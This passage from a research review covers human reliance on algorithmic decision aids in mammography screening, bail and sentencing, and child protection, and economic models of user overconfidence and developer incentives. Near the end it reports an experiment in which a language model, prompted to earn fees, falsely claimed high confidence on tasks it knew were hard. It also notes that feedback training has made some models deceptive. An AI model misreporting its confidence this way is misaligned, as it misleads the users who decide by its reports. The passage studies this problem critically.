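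In some recent studies, people still add something to what AI can do alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems. Alone, the people were right slightly more than a third of the time, but the teams were right 81.7% of the time. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given about 75%, and nobody could do that without knowing the answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at low-confidence examples on which people and an AI were about equally accurate. Three ways of combining them each raised the odds of a right answer to between 2.6 and 2.8 times the odds for either alone.

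These results suggest that an employer could keep people involved in cases where the AI's confidence is low and leave the rest to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement for chest X-rays, except that the radiologist would usually read the low-confidence cases without the AI's advice. The better arrangement depends on how much of the evidence the AI uses is already available to the radiologist, and few organisations have measured that.

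### Effort and the cost of mistakes

Kong and colleagues call their decision rule a substantial simplification. It assumes that the user adds two numbers, giving the aid's number the same weight in every case. Real users may give more weight to a reply that makes sense, as the people using Llama seem to have done. A user who can spot bad advice by reading it could benefit from an aid that should be withheld according to the model.

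Accuracy is also the model's only measure of a good decision. A missed tumour and a needless recall count as equally bad, and the main results assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Neither assumption is close to true in breast screening. Kong and colleagues extend the results to moderately unequal odds and work out a version that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but neither extension accounts for harm to patients.

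For over-reliance, the model's most important omission is that advice can change how much effort people make. In the model, the user examines all 20 of her clues whether or not she has an aid. But in an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers looked less at images on which the AI had missed a cancer. Suppose the aid with five clues leads the user to examine only ten of her own, so that τ_H falls from 2 to 1. Even at 20% overlap and with full weight on the advice, her accuracy drops to 79.2%. This is about five points below what she achieved alone, a loss more than three times the most she could lose by double counting.

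That may still be worthwhile if she uses the time to read twice as many scans, so that patients who would have waited months get a result this week.

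## What happened in clinics, courts and public agencies

In the laboratory, people often follow wrong advice that researchers have planted. It is less clear how much this harms patients, defendants and families, because algorithmic aids in daily use make different mistakes and their users know more about each case. Field studies address the question by comparing similar people whose doctor, judge or social worker did or did not have an aid.

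### Breast screening

Many insurers in the United States paid for computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) later studied its use in ordinary clinics and found that it did not make radiologists more accurate.

Newer software has done better in Sweden. In a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or software-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also advised the radiologists on what it had found.

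*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. If a radiologist relaxes because of a low score and misses a tumour, it will probably turn up later as an interval cancer. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarises earlier results from the trial.

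| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. This is the best evidence so far that a decision aid can reduce a hospital's workload without making its decisions worse.

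The interval cancer result is less certain than the table suggests. The rate in the AI group could plausibly have been from 35% lower to 18% higher than in the standard group. The trial's preset limit was a 20% increase, which the AI group narrowly met. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds tumours that would never have caused harm, and finding those does not lower the interval cancer rate.

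MASAI's radiologists had a far better aid than those in Dratsch's experiment. The workflow also limited the harm from over-reliance, because two people still read the cases most likely to be cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening in another set of mammograms. At that rate, about one such cancer in eight would go to a single radiologist, who would also see the software's lower score. Over-reliance would be most dangerous in these cases.

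The trial cannot show how often it happened, because the hospitals changed the number of readers and the advice at the same time. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists during their first reading, so they could not rely on the AI. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it did not reduce the work of the first reading.

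### Sentencing and bail

Many American judges see a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that such scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

Virginia introduced a risk score in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just above or below the cut-off for recommending an alternative punishment. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the score, but they gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people recommended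 for one.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. They found that overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because judges were harsher on people with high scores and more lenient on people with low ones. If this had put the most dangerous people in prison, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did.

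One reason is that youth raises a defendant's risk score, while judges treat it as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only 4. This complicates the simulation of New York bail decisions, which suggested that an algorithm could greatly reduce crime. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know the risk and think that he deserves another chance. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would call her decision under-reliance.

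Judges in Virginia also seemed to use the score less over time, and the same thing happened faster in a large Texas county. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that pretrial detention fell by 8.5% when the county introduced a score, but the effect did not last beyond two months (*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*).

### Advice as protection from blame

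Kentucky's judges responded more strongly, and probably not because they had learned anything about the defendants. They already had risk predictions before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation against requiring defendants to pay money for release if their predicted risk was low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk.

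The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had previously ignored, so Albright had to separate the two effects. One test used defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a prediction to see that such defendants are low-risk, yet lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say she followed the policy. In the earlier example of the acceptance rule, the user accepted advice only if it was at least 80% accurate, and any mistake cost her $10. If a mistake made by following advice costs her only $5, the threshold falls to about 73%. She would then accept worse advice without overrating it or becoming lazier.

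Public pressure can also change which advice judges follow. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Higher stakes made people in the maze experiment more careful about bad advice, but the stakes for these judges were mostly political, and detaining someone was the safer choice.

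### When judges overrule the score

In *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024), Angelova and colleagues studied whether judges are right to overrule an algorithm, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

Some judges may have wanted to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. So in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, for example, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

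On average, misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court could not identify its best judges by counting overrides. The groups seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The others were more easily swayed by unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release was charged with serious violence, they became up to 12 percentage points less likely to release other defendants.

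These results depend on estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, Angelova and colleagues did this by comparing strict and lenient judges, to whom the city assigned cases almost at random. Without that comparison, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so calling a bad override a mistake is fairer here than in Virginia. But the judges may still have cared about other things.

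### A randomised trial of bail advice

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment by showing it to the commissioners who decide on bail in a random half of hearings. The assessment rates the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Commissioners chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which required no payment.

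Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. They could calculate the recommendation even when the commissioner had not seen it.

| Commissioner's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

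Commissioners would have agreed with the formula in most cases anyway, and showing them its recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

It did not improve their accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature who then offends, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended. The second kind is invisible in any single case, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups. If *N* people in a group would offend when released on a signature, then

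total mistakes = 2 × (signature releases who offend) + (people given cash bail) − *N*.

A mistake here means giving cash bail to someone who would not have offended without it, or releasing someone without it who then offends. Nobody knows *N*, the number of people in each group who would offend if no one got cash bail, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the first, 250 get cash bail and 150 of the others offend, which makes 550 − *N* mistakes. In the second, 300 get cash bail and 130 of the others offend, which makes 560 − *N*. The second group has ten more mistakes, whatever *N* is.

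The final results also showed no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the commissioner had the score and 27% when the commissioner did not.

This doesn't show that commissioners used the score badly. Griffin and colleagues think the score was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. They also estimate that only about 5% of defendants behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect score, used perfectly, could not have prevented much crime.

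Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have done worse than the commissioners, which seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city. This may be partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Dane County's formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners who had not seen it imposed cash bail in 25%. Many of the formula's mistakes came from being too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness by setting the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. A county could make its formula less strict by changing the cut-offs, but this would not help if the scores ranked defendants badly.

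### Child protection

Social workers who handle reports of child abuse and neglect have to decide quickly which families to investigate. In one Colorado county, teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to make these decisions. Grimon and Mills ran a trial there with 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022 (*Better Together?*, 2025). For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

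Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. Neither result is conclusive on its own, and an earlier version of the paper put the fall in injuries at 29%. But all six components fell, and the index gave similar results when the researchers combined them in other ways.

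The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and they did not investigate children with high scores more often. Their meeting notes suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's history, so they could spend more of the discussion on what had changed. The score did not account for the new allegation, which the workers had just heard.

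This result is a problem for the clue-counting model in the previous section. Workers could already look up nearly everything the algorithm used, and the model predicts that an aid with so much overlap will add little or do harm. But the model assumes that users have already examined all their evidence. These workers had minutes to search through hundreds of facts, so a summary could help even though they could have found almost everything in it themselves.

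A second randomised trial also had encouraging results, but in this one decisions did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a risk score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and were more often placed in foster care, and there were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards. This probably means there was less maltreatment, although the measure misses abuse that nobody reports.

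### A fault that tested the screeners

Neither trial shows what workers do when a score is wrong, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does. The county introduced a similar score in August 2016, and the fault caused the system to miscalculate some inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the call workers had seen.

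When the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the system marked a case as a "mandatory" investigation. Workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed. They investigated 66% of the cases marked this way and 57% of those that the system marked by mistake.

The workers were better at noticing when a score was too low, and so avoided many omission errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have been marked for mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the workers saw.

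The evidence on commission errors is weaker. The workers still investigated most of the cases that the system had wrongly marked as mandatory, and they showed no clear sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Many of these cases may have deserved investigation anyway, since most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also define a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have produced, so a correctly calculated score that predicts badly doesn't count as wrong.

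The workers were well placed to catch the fault because they had heard the calls, could see the correct records in another system, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired later might not do as well.

It is harder to tell whether the score improved decisions in Allegheny County overall. Before the county introduced it, 37% of investigations led to a new case or were connected to one already open, and afterwards 44% did. Workers may have become better at choosing which families to investigate, or the reports coming in may have become more serious. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of a change in the types of calls, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule one out. There is also no record of what investigators would have found in the homes that nobody visited.

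When an agency has a fixed number of investigators, visiting one family because of its score may mean not visiting another. Grimon and Mills checked whether families without a score did worse on days when more of the other families had one. They found no evidence of this, although their estimates were imprecise.

### Why professionals override advice

People in courts and child protection overrode advice far more often than most participants in the experiments with planted errors, partly because they had useful information the algorithm lacked, such as what a caller had just said. They could also have reasons to reject a correct prediction, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient with young defendants.

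The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where the answer already exists and a careful person could find it. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do, which nobody can get right every time. Risk scores are forecasts, so we can infer little from frequent overrides in court about whether a radiologist will notice a tumour that her software missed.

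The freedom to override advice helps only if people know when to use it. Workers in Allegheny County often knew when to override, but most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not. Overrides can also be unfair. An earlier version of the Kentucky study (Albright, 2023) found that the lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges did not follow the recommendations equally for both groups. In Virginia, racial disparities in sentencing grew in the courts that responded most to the score, though not across the state as a whole.

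In Colorado, by contrast, access to the score seems to have reduced a racial disparity. Workers who couldn't see the score investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores, while workers who could see it investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 Black children were in the trial, so this result needs confirming elsewhere.

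### Mistakes too rare to count

Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss serious harm. Suppose that low scores made radiologists slightly careless, so that they missed one extra cancer for every 10,000 women screened. That would be about five women in the AI group, or 0.1 per 1,000. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women than the standard group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Researchers would need about 2.8 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.1 per 1,000.

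The AI could also have prevented more missed cancers than it caused. The trial would then correctly show a benefit, even though some women would have been harmed because a radiologist wrongly trusted a low score. In Colorado, hospital diagnoses of maltreatment were the most direct measure of what the county was trying to prevent, but they were so rare that the trial had little chance of detecting a change in them.

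A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35 interval cancers under standard reading. If over-reliance added two more, its doctors would be unlikely to notice, and the developer would probably never hear about them.

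## What overconfident users lead developers to build

Developers learn what customers want mainly from what those customers will pay for. If users don't notice a decision aid's mistakes, they will pay little to have fewer of them, and the developer has less reason to prevent them. Overconfidence in the aid can therefore make the aid worse. Most experiments cannot show this effect because the researchers set the aid's accuracy. Field studies usually can't show it either, because they follow a finished product.

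### Buyers who misjudge risk

Economists first studied this problem with ordinary products. Spence (1977), in *Consumer misperceptions, product failure and producer liability*, asked what happens when buyers misjudge how often a product fails. Suppose 4% of heaters break down, and a breakdown costs the owner $500. A better valve would halve the failure rate, saving each owner $10 on average. If buyers know this, they will pay up to $10 more for a heater with the valve, and a firm that can fit one for $6 will do so. But if they think heaters fail half as often as they do, they expect the valve to save them only $5, and the firm leaves it out.

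*Products liability, consumer misperceptions, and market power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) considers sellers with little competition. Their high prices make sales too low, but buyers who underestimate a product's danger buy more than they otherwise would, which partly offsets this. Correcting those buyers' beliefs could therefore reduce sales that were already too low.

Firms seem to respond to what people believe about risk. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* discusses how a change in the perceived risk of CT scanners affected manufacturers' incentives to innovate.

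Decision aids differ from heaters in two ways. The harm often falls on someone other than the user, such as a patient or a defendant, so it affects what the user will pay for an aid only if she has to pay for the harm or cares about it. The user can also prevent some of the harm by checking the aid's advice.

### A developer, a doctor and a patient

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) presents a model that includes both features. Suppose, for example, that a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The infection is equally likely to be bacterial or viral, and she cannot tell which. If it is bacterial, the drug gives the patient a benefit *b* with probability *v*, and otherwise does nothing because the patient would have recovered anyway. If it is viral, the drug only causes side effects, with harm *c*. Prescribing is the risky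 choice, while not prescribing is safe and has a value of zero.

Events happen in this order:

1. The developer, which has no competitors, chooses the aid's accuracy, *q*, and its price. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the one before.
2. The doctor decides whether to buy the aid. She believes its accuracy is *q̃*, which is higher than *q* if she is overconfident in it.
3. The aid predicts whether the infection is bacterial or viral.
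4. If the prediction is "bacterial", she chooses her checking effort, *e*. This is the probability that she finds out whether the drug would help this patient if the infection really were bacterial.
5. She prescribes the drug if the prediction is "bacterial", unless she has found out that it would not help.

In this model, the doctor's checking effort adds her own judgment but never tests the prediction itself. Her effort still protects some patients from wrong predictions. If she learns that a patient would recover without the drug, she doesn't prescribe it, which spares him the side effects if the infection was actually viral.

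Assume for now that the doctor pays for all the losses from wrong decisions, so that her liability share is 100%.

### How much the doctor checks

When the aid predicts a bacterial infection, the expected harm is

(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *v*)*e*] × *c*.

The first term is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The second is the chance that she prescribes the drug anyway. She holds back only if she finds out whether it would help, which has probability *e*, and the answer is no, which has probability 1 − *v*. Extra effort therefore prevents harm at a rate of (1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)*c*, and the best effort for society is the point at which this equals the cost of a little more effort. The doctor makes the same calculation with the accuracy she believes in, so she stops where

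(1 − *q̃*)(1 − *v*)*c* = marginal cost of effort.

Suppose the harm is $100, *v* is 0.5 and the aid's accuracy, *q*, is 90%. The doctor notices only half of the aid's errors, so she believes its accuracy is (1 + *q*) ÷ 2, or 95%. Extra effort is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × $100 = $5, but she thinks it is worth $2.50. If the marginal cost of effort is $10 × *e*, she chooses an effort of 0.25 when 0.5 would be best.

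Out of 1,000 predictions of a bacterial infection, 100 are wrong. A doctor with accurate beliefs would avoid 25 of the 100 harmful prescriptions, while the overconfident doctor in this example avoids about 12. Obidzinski and Oytana's first proposition is that, in general, for an aid of a given accuracy, a fully liable user makes the right amount of effort if their beliefs are accurate and too little if they are overconfident.

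Low effort can still be the right choice. A doctor who knew her aid was right 96% of the time would choose an effort of only 0.2.

### How accurate the developer makes the aid

A developer without competitors can charge the doctor as much as she thinks the aid is worth to her. That value is the net reduction she expects the aid to bring in harm, missed benefits and her own effort.

The social value of extra accuracy is

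½ × {*vb* + [1 − (1 − *v*)*e*]*c*}.

The *vb* term comes from bacterial infections that the aid would have labeled viral, leaving patients without a drug that might have helped them. The rest of the sum comes from viral infections that it would have labeled bacterial. The formula halves the sum because the aid makes each prediction half the time.

If the doctor's beliefs are accurate, the price she will pay rises by exactly this amount, so the developer chooses the best accuracy for society. If she is overconfident, the developer gains the social value multiplied by *q̃*′, the number of points her belief rises when true accuracy rises by one point. The doctor in the example notices only half of the errors, and so only half of any reduction in them. Her *q̃*′ is therefore one half, and the developer earns only half the social value of an improvement.

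Suppose the drug's benefit, *b*, is also $100. Raising the aid's accuracy from 89% to 90% costs the developer $0.30 per patient, and each further point costs $0.10 more than the last. These costs are invented, but the prices follow from the model.

| Improvement in accuracy | Cost per patient | Extra price if the doctor's beliefs are accurate | Extra price if she notices half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
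| 89% to 90% | $0.30 | $0.62 | $0.34 |
| 90% to 91% | $0.40 | $0.63 | $0.35 |
| 91% to 92% | $0.50 | $0.64 | $0.35 |
| 92% to 93% | $0.60 | $0.66 | $0.35 |
| 93% to 94% | $0.70 | $0.67 | $0.35 |

A developer stops improving its product at 93% if it sells to doctors with accurate beliefs, but at 90% if it sells to overconfident doctors, even though the next three improvements are worth more than they cost.

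The overconfident doctor's patients are worse off because her aid is less accurate and because she checks it less. Out of 1,000 predictions of a bacterial infection, the doctor with accurate beliefs and the 93% aid writes about 58 harmful prescriptions, while the overconfident doctor with the 90% aid writes about 88. With the 93% aid, the overconfident doctor would write about 64, so most of the extra harm comes from the less accurate aid the developer built. An experiment that gave both doctors the same aid would not measure that part of the harm.

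### When accuracy is too high

The developer's choice depends on how quickly the doctor's belief rises with true accuracy, not on how wrong the belief is. Suppose doctors think that an aid with 70% accuracy is right 72% of the time, and that one with 80% accuracy is right 88% of the time. Their belief rises by 1.6 points for each point of true accuracy. An improvement that saves $0.60 in losses therefore raises the price by $0.96, so the developer will make the improvement even if it costs $0.90. Obidzinski and Oytana show in their second proposition that if the user is overconfident and fully liable, accuracy is too high when *q̃*′, the rate at which belief rises with accuracy, is above one and too low when it is below one.

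Excessive accuracy is probably the rarer problem for very good aids, because nobody can believe that an aid is right more than 100% of the time. If a doctor thinks a 90% accurate aid is 95% accurate, her estimate can rise by only five points while the aid's actual accuracy can rise by ten. Her estimate could rise quickly over part of that range, perhaps when the aid first beats a specialist in a well-known test, but on average it must rise more slowly than the actual accuracy.

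There is little direct evidence on this slope. Shaw and Nave found that people's confidence did not reliably fall when their chatbot gave more wrong answers. If buyers respond just as weakly to accuracy, *q̃*′ could be far below one half, and developers would have very little reason to remove errors.

### The same mistake with a better aid

Some users may overrate every aid by a fixed amount instead of overlooking a fixed share of its errors. If the amount is five points, *q̃*′ is one and the developer earns the full value of each improvement, but the doctor still checks too little. Obidzinski and Oytana compare the size of the user's mistake with how often the aid is wrong:

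relative overconfidence = (*q̃* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

This is also the share of the gain from checking that she overlooks.

| Aid's true accuracy | Accuracy she believes it has | Real value of extra effort | Value she sees | Share she overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | $20.00 | $17.50 | One eighth |
| 80% | 85% | $10.00 | $7.50 | One quarter |
| 90% | 95% | $5.00 | $2.50 | One half |
| 95% | 100% | $2.50 | $0 | All |

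She undervalues effort by $2.50 in every row, so the mistake does not necessarily cost society more when the aid is better. But a better aid leaves fewer errors to find, so the same mistake removes a larger share of her incentive to check. With the 95% aid, she stops checking altogether.

This matters to buyers who want both a reliable aid and an attentive user. How serious a given amount of overconfidence is depends on how often the aid is wrong, so a hospital that finds its doctors' confidence in the aid is only five points too high can't conclude from that alone that overconfidence is a minor problem.

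### Users who trust the aid too little

Obidzinski and Oytana also consider users who underrate an aid, as many of Dietvorst's participants may have done after seeing a model make mistakes. Such users check more than they should, and their effect on accuracy again depends on the slope. A doctor who thinks every aid is ten points less accurate than it is will still pay the right amount for a one-point improvement, but one who thinks all aids are about equally bad will pay almost nothing for it.

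Some people also dislike using an algorithm, however accurate they think it is. This lowers what they will pay for any version of the aid. If the dislike is strong enough, the developer may build nothing, even though the aid would have reduced social cost.

### What the model leaves out

The model fixes the rule for when to prescribe, even when another rule would be better. The doctor in the model must follow a prediction of "viral" even if she thinks the aid is unreliable, whereas a real doctor could ignore it. The model also has only one kind of user, so the developer can charge her exactly what she thinks the aid is worth. In a real market, some doctors would be more overconfident than others, so a single price could not capture the full value each doctor places on the aid.

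Users can check too little because of limited attention as well as overconfidence. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) modelled users with limited attention, only some of whom are aware of it. The developer chooses how many situations the AI can handle without human help.

### Why a monopolist leaves the mistake alone

Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that it would not be rational for a monopolist developer to tell its customers they are overconfident, even when it knows they are. The antibiotic example shows why.

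The doctor who thinks the 90%-accurate aid is right 95% of the time will pay about $3.28 more per patient for it than she would if she knew its true accuracy. The developer would lose that $3.28 if it corrected her belief. She would then pay for an improvement, so the developer could raise the aid's accuracy to 93%, but it would still earn about $2.85 less per patient than it did by selling the worse aid to the overconfident doctor.

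In the model, the developer can't control her false belief. In practice, it may be able to change what she believes, because it writes the marketing and decides how the aid displays its confidence. If it raised her belief about the aid's accuracy from 95% to 96% without improving the aid, it could charge about $0.69 more per patient, compared with about $0.35 more if it raised the true accuracy by a point.

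### When the system reports its own confidence

Many AI systems can give an estimate of how likely they are to be right. An accurate estimate would prevent much over-reliance, because users could check the doubtful cases and skip the rest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens when the system earns money by appearing confident.

In their model, a user can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Delegating goes further than taking advice, but the agent also reports its confidence, which is a kind of advice that the user can choose to rely on. In the version they tested, a finished task is worth $1 to her. Doing it herself always works but takes effort worth $0.50. Delegating costs $0.10, even if the agent fails. She should therefore delegate only if the agent has at least a 60% chance of success.

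The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It observes whether a task is easy or hard, but the user sees only whether it reports high or low confidence. Some agents report honestly, and others report whichever level will earn the most in fees over two rounds.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game, because an agent could gain by lying. If users expected every agent to be honest, they would blame a failure after a high-confidence report on bad luck with an easy task, since even honest agents fail at 15% of easy tasks. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

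Reputation only partly limits this. If users trust an agent so much that they would forgive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next job, its behaviour depends on how much it values that job. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, so the agent always bluffs if it values today's fee at more than 85% of tomorrow's. Otherwise it bluffs some of the time, and more often when users think more highly of its honesty and ability.

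An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, but only if users believe that fewer than half of all agents are honest, because users may then treat a report of low confidence as a better sign than a report of high confidence.

### A language model that earned fees

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it whether each task was easy or hard, so any false report was a response to the incentives rather than an honest mistake. They varied how much the user trusted the agent and how much the current round counted, and collected about 4,000 reports.

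The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. It also did so on 56% of the hard ones, despite having information that it would probably fail them. In situations where the theory predicts that an agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It may have bluffed less than predicted because its stated estimate of how often the user would accept a confident report was about 68%, when in fact she always would have.

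These reports are much less useful to users whose tasks are mostly hard for the agent. If 80% of the tasks are easy for it, a confident report from an agent that bluffs at this rate still means about a 76% chance of success, and the user is right to delegate. If only 20% are easy, the chance is about 36%, and she would do better to finish the task herself.

Averaged over the situations tested, a user who took the agent's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information the reports no longer contain, because the agent now reports confidence on many hard tasks as well as easy ones. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover only the other 29%.

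More capable agents reduce the loss but do not eliminate it. If every agent bluffed like this and none had high ability, a trusting user would be far worse off than with no agent. She would start to benefit once about 64% of agents had high ability, but would still lose 36% of the possible gains even if all of them did.

The researchers also tested the model on mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right. It was already overconfident without the game, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. The game doubled that gap. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time without the game and 74% of the time with it.

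These results come from one model that was prompted to maximise its fees and, in the main experiment, was also described in the prompt as "strategic". They do not show how often commercial products bluff. The simulated user also followed the rules of probability perfectly, which real users do not. Most worryingly, a developer could create a similar incentive without meaning to. Arghal and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models on human feedback, and that this has made some models deceptive or too eager to please. If people prefer confident answers, training on their ratings could reward unfounded confidence.

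Small changes to the prompt also had a large effect on a trusting user's loss, which was 68% with the version in the main experiment and 85% with the worst alternative. In a real product, the developer writes such instructions, and users usually can't see them.

### When users stop checking the developer

The doctor in the antibiotic example checks to make a better decision about one patient. Her checking could also discipline the developer, if she would stop using an aid she found unsafe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this second effect. It defines trust as checking less often, and in its model users and developers copy whichever strategies have worked best for others.

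Developers in the model sell either a safe product or an unsafe one. Some users always adopt the product without checking it, and some never adopt it. Others check every time and stop using it if it is unsafe. A fourth group checks every time until they have seen enough good or bad behaviour, and only occasionally after that.

In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 in each of ten rounds in which someone uses its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5 per round, while the penalty for an unsafe one is only 0.1. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round.

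| | User never checks | User checks and leaves if the product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe product | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe product | 3.9 | 0.39 |

If everyone uses the product at first, developers do better with a safe one as long as at least about 11% of users check, so this minority protects everyone else. But checking takes effort, and users who see that products are safe can leave it to others. If too many do, unsafe products become profitable again.

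In the simulations, developers came to make only safe products when the cost of checking was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, the market repeated a cycle in which users checked less, developers made less safe products, users checked more and developers improved safety. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products and users then abandoned the technology.

Bashir and colleagues find three states in which such a market can settle:

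- Developers make unsafe products and nobody uses them. This can last if unsafe products leave users worse off than no product.
- Developers make unsafe products and everybody uses them. This can last if the products still bring users some benefit and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers make safe products and everybody uses them. This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

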